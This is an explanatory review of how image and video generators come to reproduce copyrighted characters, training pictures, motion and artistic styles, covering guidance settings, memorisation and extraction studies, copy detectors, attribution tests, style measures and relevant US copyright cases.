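The company's own sample prompts show how much there is to specify. One of them, for a clip of a singer walking from her dressing room to the stage, uses about 150 words to describe the camera movements, the red curtain, the staff member with the microphone, the lighting and the glow sticks in the crowd. But it does not describe the singer's face, hair or clothes, and it specifies only that she sings "citypop", so the model must supply the melody and the words.

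The prompt "a plumber runs through a video game level" leaves the model to choose the plumber's face, clothes and way of moving, as well as the scenery, enemies, music, sound effects and perhaps a voice. Any of these can be strongly associated with a particular game in the training data. For example, a clip could show an original plumber collecting coins with a chime much like the one in Super Mario Bros.

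Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clip has ten such elements and each has a 5% chance of resembling something protected. If the choices were independent, the chance of at least one resemblance would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But the choices depend on each other. A model that has drawn Mario's face is more likely to add his world and his music. Resemblances would therefore tend to cluster, so fewer clips would contain any, but those clips would contain more of them.

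ByteDance Seed advertises that main characters stay the same across cuts and when users extend a clip. A face that the model supplies in the opening shot can therefore persist through several minutes of video without another request from the user. This reasoning implies a greater infringement risk in video, but there is still no measured rate for vague prompts to current video models to check it against.

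### Whether closer adherence raises the risk

The main argument that closer adherence to prompts raises the risk is based on guidance. Developers raise guidance to make pictures match their prompts better, but this also strengthens whatever associations the words already carry. In the toy example, raising guidance from w = 1 to w = 3 makes a character appear in nearly all pictures, up from 60%.

Teotia and colleagues came close to testing this on real pictures. They ran one proprietary flow-based model at three guidance settings, keeping everything else the same. An automatic judge estimated how strongly each picture showed an attribute, such as metal for a table. For prompts that requested the attribute, they calculated how far its score exceeded those of the alternatives. For prompts that left it open, they calculated how unevenly the model treated the options. The second column of the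 table shows how closely the model followed stated details, and the third shows how strong its defaults were (1 minus the published variety score).

| Guidance | Lead of the requested attribute | Unevenness when the prompt leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| 5.0 | 0.309 | 0.191 |
| 7.5 | 0.315 | 0.198 |

Both figures rose by about a fifth, mostly between guidance settings of 2.0 and 5.0. In this model, stronger guidance improved adherence and also made the defaults more dominant, as the argument implies. But the result covers only one model, and the defaults were wooden tables and perched birds. It makes a similar effect on characters plausible but does not measure it.

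Guidance can also lower the risk. Suppose the user asks for a young woman in grey overalls who works as a plumber in a video game. Mario fits this prompt worse than a generic plumber does, say with probability 0.01 against 0.05. With the same number of pictures of each as before, his share is about 5% at w = 1 and 0.2% at w = 3. His share falls because guidance favours the pictures that fit the prompt best, which here are those of generic plumbers. A model that ignored the grey overalls would be more likely to return Mario.

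In the study by Teotia and colleagues, models followed prompts for glass tables and military planes, even though these depart from the models' defaults. But models are much better at including a requested detail than at leaving one out. When asked for a bed without pillows or a blanket, all four models tended to draw them anyway. A user who writes "a plumber without a red cap" may therefore get the red cap, and has a better chance of avoiding it by asking for a green helmet.

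Guidance also does little when the words have no strong association with a protected character. If Mario and the generic plumbers both fit the caption with probability 0.1, his share stays at 20% for every value of w, because guidance weights both equally. Pfrommer and colleagues found, however, that real guidance can favour one outcome even when both fit equally well. But for a prompt such as "a dog in a park", that outcome will most likely be a common breed on a lawn, which no one holds rights to.

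Much of the disagreement depends on what "following the prompt" means. Generators learn which pictures tend to appear with which captions, so stronger guidance favours Mario because he is the more typical match for "videogame, plumber". An invented plumber satisfies those words just as fully, so if a model scored pictures only on whether they satisfied the prompt, stronger guidance would not favour Mario.

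The effect of better adherence on vague prompts can therefore depend on how developers achieve it. Raising guidance exaggerates typical matches. Better captions or a better text encoder could instead help a model separate what the words require from what usually accompanies them, which might reduce the risk. This may partly explain why the open models with the best consistency scores in the tests by He and colleagues did not produce the most copyrighted characters.

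Detailed descriptions of a character remain the simpler case, since following the prompt more closely makes the picture look more like the character, whichever method produced it. More generally, stronger guidance is riskiest when the prompt's words fit protected characters much better than they fit anything else. Some of these prompts are short combinations such as "videogame, plumber", and others list a character's distinctive features. The same risk applies to words that fit several protected characters, such as "superhero", because guidance that moves the output from Superman to Batman does not help the user. The risk is lower when a prompt has many unprotected matches or includes a clear detail that no famous character shares.

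No published study appears to have varied adherence alone and counted how often unrequested characters appear. Hoag and colleagues compared many models but ran all the open ones at the same guidance setting. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and other characters generated by CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained on openly licensed photographs, at guidance settings from 10 to 20. High guidance may have helped bring out weak associations, but prompts such as "Spider Man solo" named the character, and the pictures were all made at high settings, so they don't show what lower ones would have produced. On the separate question of close copies of training material, *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that stronger guidance increased copying, while *Memorization in 3D Shape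 Generation* (2025) found that copying peaked at a guidance setting of w = 3 and then declined.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply with an open model by running the same vague prompts and starting noises at guidance settings from 1 to 10, then having people count the protected characters in the outputs. If guidance works on characters as it does in the toy example, then as guidance increases, the count should climb for "videogame, plumber", barely change for "a dog in a park", and fall for a plumber in a green helmet. To separate the effect of guidance from other kinds of prompt adherence, they could repeat the test on two versions of a model that differ only in how detailed their training captions were.

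## Memorised images, learned characters and copied motion

A model can reproduce a training picture of Mario almost exactly, such as the cover of a game. It can also draw him in a scene that no training picture shows, such as mending a sink in a snowstorm, because it has learned what he looks like. Most research on memorisation counts only copies of particular pictures. The character tests by He and colleagues and by Hoag and colleagues count both kinds of output, because the judge identifies the character without checking whether the picture copies a particular original.

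### Why copy detectors miss a learned character

To count copies automatically, researchers need a rule for when two pictures are the same. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) measured the root-mean-square difference between the pixels of two pictures and generally treated a distance of up to 0.15 as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a compressed JPEG changes it by about 0.02. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was recognisably him, but the nearest training picture was more than 0.3 away, so it did not count as memorised. They deliberately chose a strict definition, and noted that new, recognisable pictures of a person could still harm privacy.

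Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a looser rule, under which a generated picture contains copied material if any object in it, in the foreground or background, appears identically in a training picture, apart from small changes such as flipping or cropping. They searched for such objects partly with SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise altered copies of a picture. SSCD encodes each picture as numbers and scores pairs by cosine similarity, with 1 as the closest match.

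A new drawing of Mario in a new pose would usually pass both tests. Somepalli and colleagues left out style and looser resemblance because these are subjective and people do not usually consider them infringement. That is a good reason to leave out style, but not characters in new poses, which copyright can protect.

A character test will also miss some copying that a copy detector should flag, such as when a model reproduces a shop's photograph of a sofa.

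Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, give a mathematical reason why stopping exact copies does not stop a character from appearing. Let α be the share of training pictures that show the character. Let δ be the total variation distance between the training pictures and the model's output, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of pictures. Then

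probability that the model draws the character ≥ α − δ

Suppose 60% of the training pictures matching "videogame, plumber" show Mario, and the percentage in the model's output for this prompt is within 10 percentage points of that. Each picture it generates then has at least a 50% chance of showing Mario, even if the model never repeats a training picture. A user who generates four pictures has at least a 93.75% chance of seeing him (1 − 0.5⁴).

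Kothandaraman and Pytlarz present the bound without a prompt, which makes it much less useful. If Mario appears in 0.01% of all training pictures, the formula guarantees nothing unless the model's output matches the training data to within 0.01 percentage points, and real models are very unlikely to be that accurate.

They also ran a small experiment with Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. Their starting model drew a generic panda when asked for "a panda doing kung fu". After they fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on a single picture of Po, the same prompt produced his distinctive features. Training on one picture is an extreme case, but it shows how a generic phrase can become an indirect anchor.

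Researchers who study language models face a related problem in deciding what counts as evidence of memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is what a model stores, from extraction, which is what it outputs. The usual standard for extracted text is a match of at least about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidences. The prompt must also not give away the answer, because a chatbot that repeats the first line of a novel from its prompt has only followed an instruction.

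A picture of Mario is better evidence that the model has learned the character when the prompt was "videogame, plumber" than when the prompt described his cap and overalls.

### How researchers extracted training pictures

Carlini and colleagues looked for copies of training pictures in the output of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million pictures. They used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures as prompts and generated 500 pictures per caption, each from different starting noise, for a total of 175 million.

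Ordinary prompts give varied results, so the researchers took near-identical results as a sign of a memorised picture. They flagged a caption when at least ten of the 500 pictures generated from it were nearly the same. To avoid matching pictures that merely shared a grey background, they cut each picture into sixteen tiles and judged similarity by the worst-matching pair of tiles. They then checked the flagged pictures against the training data and found 107 copies, 94 with the 0.15 threshold and another 13 by eye.

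Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. Most of the rest showed products for sale, logos or posters. About 35% of the originals carried an explicit notice restricting their use, and another 61% had no notice but may have fallen under a website's general copyright terms.

The copying rate of about one in a million that people sometimes quote for this result is too low, because it divides the number of distinct copied pictures by the total number of pictures generated. The method flagged only captions that gave at least ten near-identical pictures, so the number of copies was probably at least ten times higher. However, the researchers chose the captions most likely to produce copies, so ordinary prompts should produce them less often.

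The same procedure found 23 copies among the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of Imagen, a larger Google model. Carlini and colleagues considered Imagen much more prone to memorisation, but the comparison is uneven because the Stable Diffusion test covered far more than the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. Their test of unusual pictures is stronger evidence. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training pictures, none of which had duplicates, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual.

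The researchers also trained sixteen small models, each on half of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. From about a million generated pictures they recovered 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5% of the set. A fixed distance threshold failed because nearly every "copy" it found was a plain blue sky or a green field, and resemblance is weak evidence of copying when many pictures look alike. They instead counted a picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training picture than to other similar ones.

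Somepalli and colleagues' 2022 study used more typical captions, 9,000 of them chosen at random from Stable Diffusion's training data. They generated an image from each and searched for matches among 12 million training pictures. About 170 images (1.88%) had an SSCD similarity score above 0.5, and many of those contained clear copying. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training pictures, so it probably missed other copies.

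None of the copied pictures was the one originally paired with the caption. For example, adding the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time, probably because sellers often show different prints above the same sofa. Shortening a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave* to "painting" and "wave" still produced images that kept the shape of the original wave. That print is out of copyright, but a model could learn a protected picture in the same way.

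The most relevant figure for vague prompts comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), which ran 100,000 random prompts written by real people on Stable Diffusion 2.1. About 1,200 of the resulting pictures (1.2%) had a similarity score above 0.5 when compared with a sample of 400 million training pictures. In one case, the picture generated from a request for a flower made of fire on a black background closely matched a training picture of orchids.

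The true rate could be lower than 1.2%, because some of those matches were false alarms caused by simple textures, or higher, because the search covered only about 40% of the training data. Some prompts also named the subject of the matching image, such as the actor Jake Gyllenhaal. The study shows that ordinary prompts can return existing pictures, but it does not give a rate for vague prompts, and it did not count characters shown in new poses.

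### Duplicated pictures and duplicated captions

Most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. This doesn't prove that duplication was the cause, because they had searched among duplicated pictures. In a 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues started from random captions and found a similar pattern. The training pictures behind close matches appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a typical training picture.

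Duplication is only part of the explanation. Stable Diffusion 2.1 learned from data with many duplicates removed, but it produced the matches in the test with real prompts. In 2023, Somepalli and colleagues therefore tested the effect of captions by training copies of that model further on small sets of pictures, changing only the captions.

The model copied least when every picture had the caption "An image" and most when each picture had its own description. Captions made of six random words or word pieces fell in between, even though each was unique. Captions seem to help the model retrieve stored pictures, and to work best when they are both specific and related to what the picture shows.

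A second experiment varied how often pictures repeated. Copying tended to increase with the number of repeats when each repeat had the same caption, but it fell with more repeats when the captions varied. The varied captions were drawn from twenty machine-written ones for each picture. With so many captions for the same picture, the model did not associate it strongly with any one of them.

Unlike a duplicated photograph, a famous character such as Mario appears in the training data in thousands of different pictures with varied captions. Removing duplicates would delete extra copies of one promotional picture but leave the other pictures, which also show what he looks like. Varied captions might make a model less likely to copy any particular picture of Mario, but, like detailed captions, they could also link his appearance to more words. Changes that reduce image copying may therefore do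 little to stop models from reproducing characters. I know of no experiment that has tested this directly.

### Detecting a copy before the picture is finished

A memorised prompt is one that leads a model to reproduce a training picture. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a way to recognise such prompts without searching the training data. They used the two predictions that guidance combines at every step, one made with the prompt and one without it. Their score is the average size of the difference:

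d = (1/T) Σ ‖prediction with the prompt − prediction without it‖

T is the number of steps, and the double bars denote the overall size of the difference. The starting noise strongly influences the picture's layout and colours for most prompts. A memorised prompt gives nearly the same picture whatever the noise, so its words must be changing the prediction far more than usual. Guidance then multiplies this difference.

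The researchers tested the score on 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion and 2,000 prompts that they assumed were not memorised. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the second group. After the first step of generating a single picture, which took about 0.2 seconds, the method caught 76% of the memorised prompts. After ten steps it caught 94%. An older method that compared sixteen finished pictures caught 52% and took about 40 seconds.

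These results are good, but memorised prompts are rare outside the laboratory. If 1.2% of real prompts led to copies, the one-step test would correctly flag about 900 out of 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than half its warnings would be false alarms.

Wen and colleagues used the same difference to find which words matter, by calculating how strongly each word affected it. Replacing the two most important words usually stopped the prompt from producing the stored picture, while large changes to other words did not. Some of the important words were symbols or looked trivial, so a user would have trouble guessing them. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention (2024)* looks at attention, the weight the network gives to each part of the prompt. Memorised prompts had a different pattern of attention from ordinary ones,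 and one version of the test for this pattern also needs only the first step.

These detectors may not work for characters. The starting noise can still determine Mario's pose, the viewpoint and the background, so the prompt may not change the prediction as much as it does for a fixed photograph. Wen and colleagues did not test prompts for characters separately. If any of their 2,000 ordinary prompts returned a familiar character in varied poses, the study counted those prompts as not memorised.

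#### When guidance leads to a copy

Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, changed the step at which guidance begins. For memorised prompts, they found that guidance during an early stretch of the process led to the stored picture from almost any starting noise. They call this stretch an attraction basin. When they delayed guidance until the process had left the basin, the model usually made a new picture.

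The change can be abrupt. Steps count down from about 1,000 as the noise disappears. For one memorised prompt, a headline about a radio show by the musician St. Vincent, starting guidance at step 779 or earlier reproduced the training picture, but starting it at step 759, the next step in the fifty-step process, gave a different picture. In some models, the turning point depends on the prompt and the starting noise. In a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on 10,000 pictures, it was always around step 500.

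This is stronger evidence about guidance than a comparison between models, because the prompt, the model and the starting noise all stayed the same. Early guidance helped cause these copies. The pictures made with later guidance still matched their prompts, so copying was not necessary to follow the prompt. If guidance began too late, however, the pictures no longer followed the prompt well.

The experiment used prompts tied to particular training pictures, so it does not show whether "videogame, plumber" has a similar basin that leads to many different pictures of Mario instead of one.

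### Whether a stored picture has a location

If a model kept each memorised picture in a few of its weights (the numbers set during training), a developer could find those weights and delete them. Two methods, NeMo and Wanda, seemed to do this. After they removed a small set of weights, most memorised prompts stopped producing their pictures.

In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether the altered model still contained the memorised pictures. They took the encoded form of a memorised prompt and adjusted its numbers over fifty rounds, each time to help the model reconstruct the target picture more closely. This search can reach inputs that no ordinary sentence would produce. They counted a picture as still present if at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7 on SSCD.

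After deletion with NeMo, the original prompts recovered 20% of the memorised pictures, while the adjusted inputs recovered 99%. After deletion with Wanda, the figures were 0% and 72%. Because enough adjustment can make a model draw almost anything, the researchers also searched for inputs that would reproduce training pictures the model had not memorised. Fifty rounds of adjustment recovered almost none of these, and reliably reproducing an arbitrary picture took more than 500. The deletion methods had therefore mostly stopped the original prompts from producing the memorised pictures, without removing the pictures from the model.

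Three further findings suggest that memorised pictures are not stored in one place. Inputs that triggered the same picture were spread widely through the space of encoded prompts. They also activated different parts of the network, and the two deletion methods selected different weights for the same picture. A character learned from thousands of pictures is probably at least as spread out, though the study did not test that.

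Kowalczuk and colleagues ran their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, because it is the only one with a large public list of memorised prompts. They note that newer models are trained on more carefully selected data with fewer duplicates and memorise less. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models (2026)* still describes the 2023 procedure of Carlini and colleagues as the canonical extraction attack on diffusion models.

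The old rates for copying individual pictures may therefore be too high for current image models. But the March 2026 tests by Hoag and colleagues showed that models still reproduce copyrighted characters.

### Copied frames and copied motion

A video model can copy what a clip looks like, how things in it move, or both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) defined and measured these two kinds of copying separately in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*.

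Content memorisation occurs when any frame of a generated video reproduces a training image or a frame of a training video. The researchers use SSCD to compare every generated frame with every frame of the training clip, and keep the highest score. This method agreed better with human labels of 1,000 generated clips than an earlier one that required the whole video to match, since a single copied frame can be enough to cause a problem.

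Motion memorisation occurs when the movement in a generated video matches that in a training video, even if the content looks different. The researchers measure this with optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. They compare the movement over three successive frame changes and keep the best match. They also leave out still scenes and simple camera pans, because their movement looks alike in many unrelated videos. This filter raised agreement with human labels from 0.76 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

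The researchers tested for copies by prompting four text-to-video models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public video collection that many developers have used. They also tested RaMViD, which generates clips without a prompt and was trained on UCF-101, a smaller collection. The table shows the share of generated clips that counted as copies.

| Model | Training material searched | Copied content | Copied motion |
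|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M videos | 18% | 33% |
| ModelScope | LAION pictures | 15% | does not apply |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M videos | 20% | 25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M videos | 4% | 19% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M videos | 4% | 23% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 videos | 45% | 24% |

These rates apply to captions chosen because they were likely to cause copying, and users' own prompts would probably produce much less of it. The threshold for counting content as copied was also lower than in the image studies, an SSCD score of 0.4 instead of 0.5 or 0.7. But LaVie and the two VideoCrafter models were also trained on private videos that the researchers could not search, so they may have copied more than the table shows.

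The LAION row shows copying that comes from an image model. ModelScope's developers started with Stable Diffusion and trained it on video. Starting from an image model can carry over memorised pictures, although earlier researchers had suggested that it would reduce the copying of videos. When Chen and colleagues gave ModelScope prompts known to make Stable Diffusion reproduce its training pictures, 15% of the clips contained copied content. If individual pictures survive the change to video, a character learned from thousands of pictures probably does too.

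Copied motion is harder to connect to infringement. Chen and colleagues were mainly concerned about privacy, because the way a person walks can identify them. Their examples include a plane flying over a road sign and a waving flag, movements that copyright is unlikely to protect. US copyright can protect a choreographed dance, so a clip of a different dancer performing the same steps could raise a copyright problem even if no frame looked familiar.

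Like the image tests, the motion test can miss some copying. It compares movement at the same points on the screen, so it would probably not detect Mario's characteristic jump if the model drew it from another angle. The models in the table date from 2022 to early 2024, and their rates are a poor guide to current systems that generate much longer clips with sound.

### Tracing a picture to its source

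An artist who sees a familiar-looking picture may want to prove that the model took it from her work. One test is to check what the model would have produced if it had never seen that work. Dai and Gifford (2026) ran this test on a large scale in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They removed one item at a time from the training data, regenerated the picture with the same starting noise and prompt, and measured the largest change that any removal caused. If that change is small, no single item was responsible for the picture.

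Retraining a model for each removal would take far too much computation, so the researchers built models from separately trained parts and averaged their predictions. With four parts and six artists, for example, each artist's work goes into a different pair of parts. To remove an artist, the researchers switch off her pair, and at least one of the remaining parts has still learned from each of the other artists. The number of artists the method can handle grows quickly with the number of parts. With twelve parts, and each artist's work in six of them, it could handle 924 artists, more than the 744 in one of the study's examples.

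The researchers trained 24 such models on sets of 256 to 162,770 pictures, including handwritten digits, clothes, faces and art. The larger the training set, the less the results changed when they removed one picture, all the pictures of one person or all the work of one artist. This also held for models that followed text prompts, when they removed a fixed proportion of the data, and when they retrained more than a thousand small models from scratch as a check. In a test with simple black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures did not change, whichever training picture they removed.

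As training sets grew, resemblance became a poor guide to which artworks had shaped a generated picture. One model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of his work from the training set hardly changed the picture. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the artist behind the closest match changed the result considerably.

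Dai and Gifford suggest that large training sets repeat the same features in many places, so the rest of the data makes up for whatever is missing. Their largest set was thousands of times smaller than those used to train some commercial models. They expect the effect to be at least as strong in those models, although they accept that such models can reproduce individual pictures, especially duplicated ones.

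This result does not mean that a generated Mario has no source. If a model was trained on thousands of pictures of him, removing one will change nothing, because the others are enough. Removing one artist's work would not be enough either, since the pictures include many game screenshots, advertisements and works by fans. Removing every picture of Mario would almost certainly change what the model generates for the prompt "videogame, plumber". Dai and Gifford did not test this, and they say their findings do not rule out tracing a result to a larger group of pictures.

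The distinction affects how an owner can prove copying. In US copyright cases, an owner without direct evidence of copying usually relies on similarity and on access, meaning a reasonable opportunity for the alleged copier to see the work. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". I think this is mistaken in most cases. If a picture was in the training data, the developer's system had access to it, even if removing it would not change a particular result. Their test can weaken the claim that the picture caused that result.

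This could be a serious difficulty for the owner of one little-known illustration, because a resemblance might be a coincidence and the test could suggest that it was. The owner of a famous character has an easier case, because the distinctive features all come from the character, whichever pictures the model learned them from. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), expects attribution to fail for the models that matter and says courts will need other ways to assess copying.

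Gifford told MIT that companies should use the method to show that their pictures do not derive from individual people or works. A company could keep generating pictures until it found one that no single removal from the training data changed much. But a picture of Mario could easily pass that test because he is so common in the data. To rule him out, a company would have to test the effect of removing every image of him, or check whether he appears in the picture.

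Some researchers are trying to trace particular features instead of whole pictures. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH (2026)* measures how training examples support one chosen feature and how that support changes as the noise disappears. Such a method might identify the group of pictures that taught a model to put Mario's red cap on a plumber. The study leaves stronger tests of cause and effect to future work.

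## When the output resembles a style and not a character

A picture can look like the work of a known artist without showing anything the artist drew. The resemblance comes from the range of colours, the thickness and looseness of the lines, the texture of the paint or paper, and the arrangement of the parts. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or a movement. Image models learn to associate names with styles from captions, much as they learn characters, so "Van Gogh" in a prompt makes thick, swirling strokes more likely.

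### How researchers measure style

An older measure uses Gram matrices. A neural network marks where patterns such as diagonal edges or patches of blue appear in a picture, and the matrix records how strongly each pair of patterns occurs together, regardless of where in the picture they are. *StyleJudge* (2026) compared this measure with human ratings of 728 pairs of pictures from style transfer, in which a program redraws a picture in another style. The correlation was close to zero (0.041).

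Somepalli and colleagues built a newer measure, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD). They trained a network on 511,921 pictures whose captions mention at least one of 3,840 artists, movements or media. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists of pictures with a shared tag closer together. For a picture i and another picture j with the same tag, training reduces a penalty of roughly

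−log [exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two lists, the sum covers the other pictures in the batch, and τ is 0.1. Suppose the batch consists of two paintings by Seurat and one by Monet. If the first Seurat has a similarity of 0.8 to the second and 0.5 to the Monet, the fraction is about 0.95 and the penalty is about 0.05. If the similarities are swapped, the penalty is about 3, so training changes the network much more.

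Somepalli and colleagues also trained the network to match flipped, rotated and resized copies of the same picture. Most training of this kind also blurs the copies or changes their colours, which teaches a network to ignore texture and colour. Because both are part of style, the researchers left these changes out.

They scored a generated picture by comparing its list with the average list for the artist's real works. They tried this on 96 artists, asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a painting in the style of" each one. Georges Seurat scored high and the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low. The researchers learned only afterwards that the model's training data reportedly excluded Rutkowski's work, which makes his low score a good check on the method. After looking through the results, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly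 indicates it is present.

Those cut-offs do not work for every artist. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether an artist's real works resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's:

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − median similarity to the closest other artist

The gap was negative for 20 of 89 artists, meaning that their works were typically less similar to each other than to another artist's. Landscapes by Isaac Levitan, for example, had a median similarity of 0.289 to each other and 0.319 to those of Ivan Shishkin, another Russian painter. The samples were small, so most of the 20 cases are doubtful individually, but Frochte found similar rates in two larger collections when matching the number of artists and works.

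Frochte used four image models to imitate eight artists. CSD ranked the intended artist first in 88 of 95 pictures for the four artists with a positive gap, but in only 1 of 92 for the four with a negative gap. A high score can therefore show that a picture belongs to a tradition without showing whose style it is.

### How many pictures a model needs to see

A model can imitate an artist only if it has learned enough about that artist's work. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find the smallest number of training pictures a model needs to do this, which they call the imitation threshold. The ideal experiment would train many models, each with a different number of pictures by the same artist. They estimated that this could cost $10 million for a single artist, so they compared different artists within existing models.

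They took two sets of 400 artists, classical and modern, and estimated how many pictures by each artist were in the training data. Only about 60% of the pictures whose captions named an artist or public figure in the study showed that person or style, so they checked the pictures against known examples instead of relying on captions alone. They then generated 1,000 pictures per artist from prompts such as "An artwork in the style of X" and used CSD to score their similarity to the training pictures. Finally, they sorted the artists by number of training pictures and used a statistical method to find the first point where the average score jumped.

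| Model | Training data | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | LAION-2B, English captions | 112 pictures | 198 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 185 pictures | 241 pictures |

The thresholds for faces were higher, from 234 to 527. Verma and colleagues summarise their results as a range of 200 to 600 and conclude that models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. Three of their four thresholds for art are below 200, so the conclusion does not hold for styles.

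An art expert rated pictures for twenty of the artists, half of them below the threshold, and the ratings agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. Some apparent exceptions came from miscounting. Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have only 19 training pictures, but another 15,850 had captions that called him just "Mossa".

The method assumes that artists are equally easy to learn and that every picture contributes equally. Frochte's results suggest a further problem, because an artist with few training pictures could score well if the model was trained on many by a similar artist, as Levitan might because of Shishkin's forest paintings.

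The thresholds also apply only to the original training. A user who trains a finished model further on one artist's work can get an imitation from far fewer pictures. No one seems to have tested the thresholds on newer models, and doing so would require training data that the companies behind the leading image services do not publish.

### One artist's look or a blend

Every prompt in the threshold study named an artist. When a prompt names no artist, the model could return one identifiable artist's style or a blend of many, and there is little evidence about which happens.

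The best evidence for a common default look comes from Midjourney. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 750,000 Midjourney images and found groups of similar images with unrelated prompts. For example, the prompt "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from discarded food, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. The researchers suggest that a model falls back on generic or frequent patterns when it does not recognise the words.

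That differs from a vague prompt. "A painting of a harbour" leaves the style open, but every word in it is familiar, and Simonen and colleagues found that familiar words pull the output away from the default images. They did not check whether the default look matched any particular artist's.

The evidence that output can resemble a single artist's style comes from cartoons. In August 2026 a fan of the singer Dolly Parton asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and got one signed "BLOPER", the pen name of the cartoonist Brendan Loper. The fan had not named a cartoonist, and the magazine publishes many. Loper had not drawn the cartoon, but strangers wrote to ask whether he had, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026), which reports on an investigation by the journalism site Nieman Lab. Nieman Lab documented the signatures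 of more than fifteen of the magazine's cartoonists in ChatGPT's pictures.

A signature does not prove that the rest of the drawing is in that person's style. The model may blend the work of dozens of cartoonists and add a signature because many of its training pictures are signed in the corner. The people who wrote to Loper may have recognised only the name. Because Nieman Lab looked for examples, its count does not show how often they occur.

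The prompt's narrowness probably matters, as it does for characters. Thousands of artists fit the word "painting", so no single artist is likely to dominate the result. "A park scene made of tiny dots of colour" fits Seurat much better than anyone else. To test this, researchers could generate pictures from prompts that name no artist and ask experts whose work the pictures resemble. CSD alone would not be enough, because it often confuses artists of the same tradition.

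### Where a style request brings in protected work

Even a close imitation of an artist's style is usually lawful in the United States, because copyright law treats style as closer to an idea than to expression. Judge Learned Hand explained the reasoning in a 1930 ruling about a film accused of copying a play, in a passage that Digital Law Online reproduces. A play can be described at many levels of generality, from every detail of the plot to little more than the title. Protection has to stop at some level, or the playwright could prevent others from using the underlying ideas. For a picture, the most detailed level is the drawing itself, and "soft colours and rounded faces" is a much more general description.

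In March 2025, users uploaded their own photographs and asked ChatGPT to redraw them in the style of Studio Ghibli. *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI moved to restrict such requests within days of releasing the image generator, citing "important questions and concerns" from the creative community.

In most of these pictures, the photograph determined the people, their poses and the setting, so the model had to supply little beyond the style. Without a photograph, it has to supply more. If a user asks for "a girl meeting a forest spirit, Studio Ghibli style", the model has to supply the spirit's design, and the creatures that appear most often with the studio's name in its training data are the studio's own, such as Totoro. The style words then act as an indirect anchor for a character. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

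A distinctive composition can also be protected. In March 1976 the New Yorker printed a cover by Saul Steinberg that mocked New Yorkers' view of the world. Quimbee's *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* describes four city blocks in the foreground, with the detail fading beyond the Hudson River towards other cities and countries. Columbia Pictures later advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a similar poster. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1987), a federal court in New York ruled for Steinberg. Anyone could use the idea that a city's residents see it as the centre of the world, but the poster had also copied how Steinberg drew and arranged the scene. The court added that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'", so a similar style can strengthen a claim that a particular picture was copied, even though nobody owns the style.

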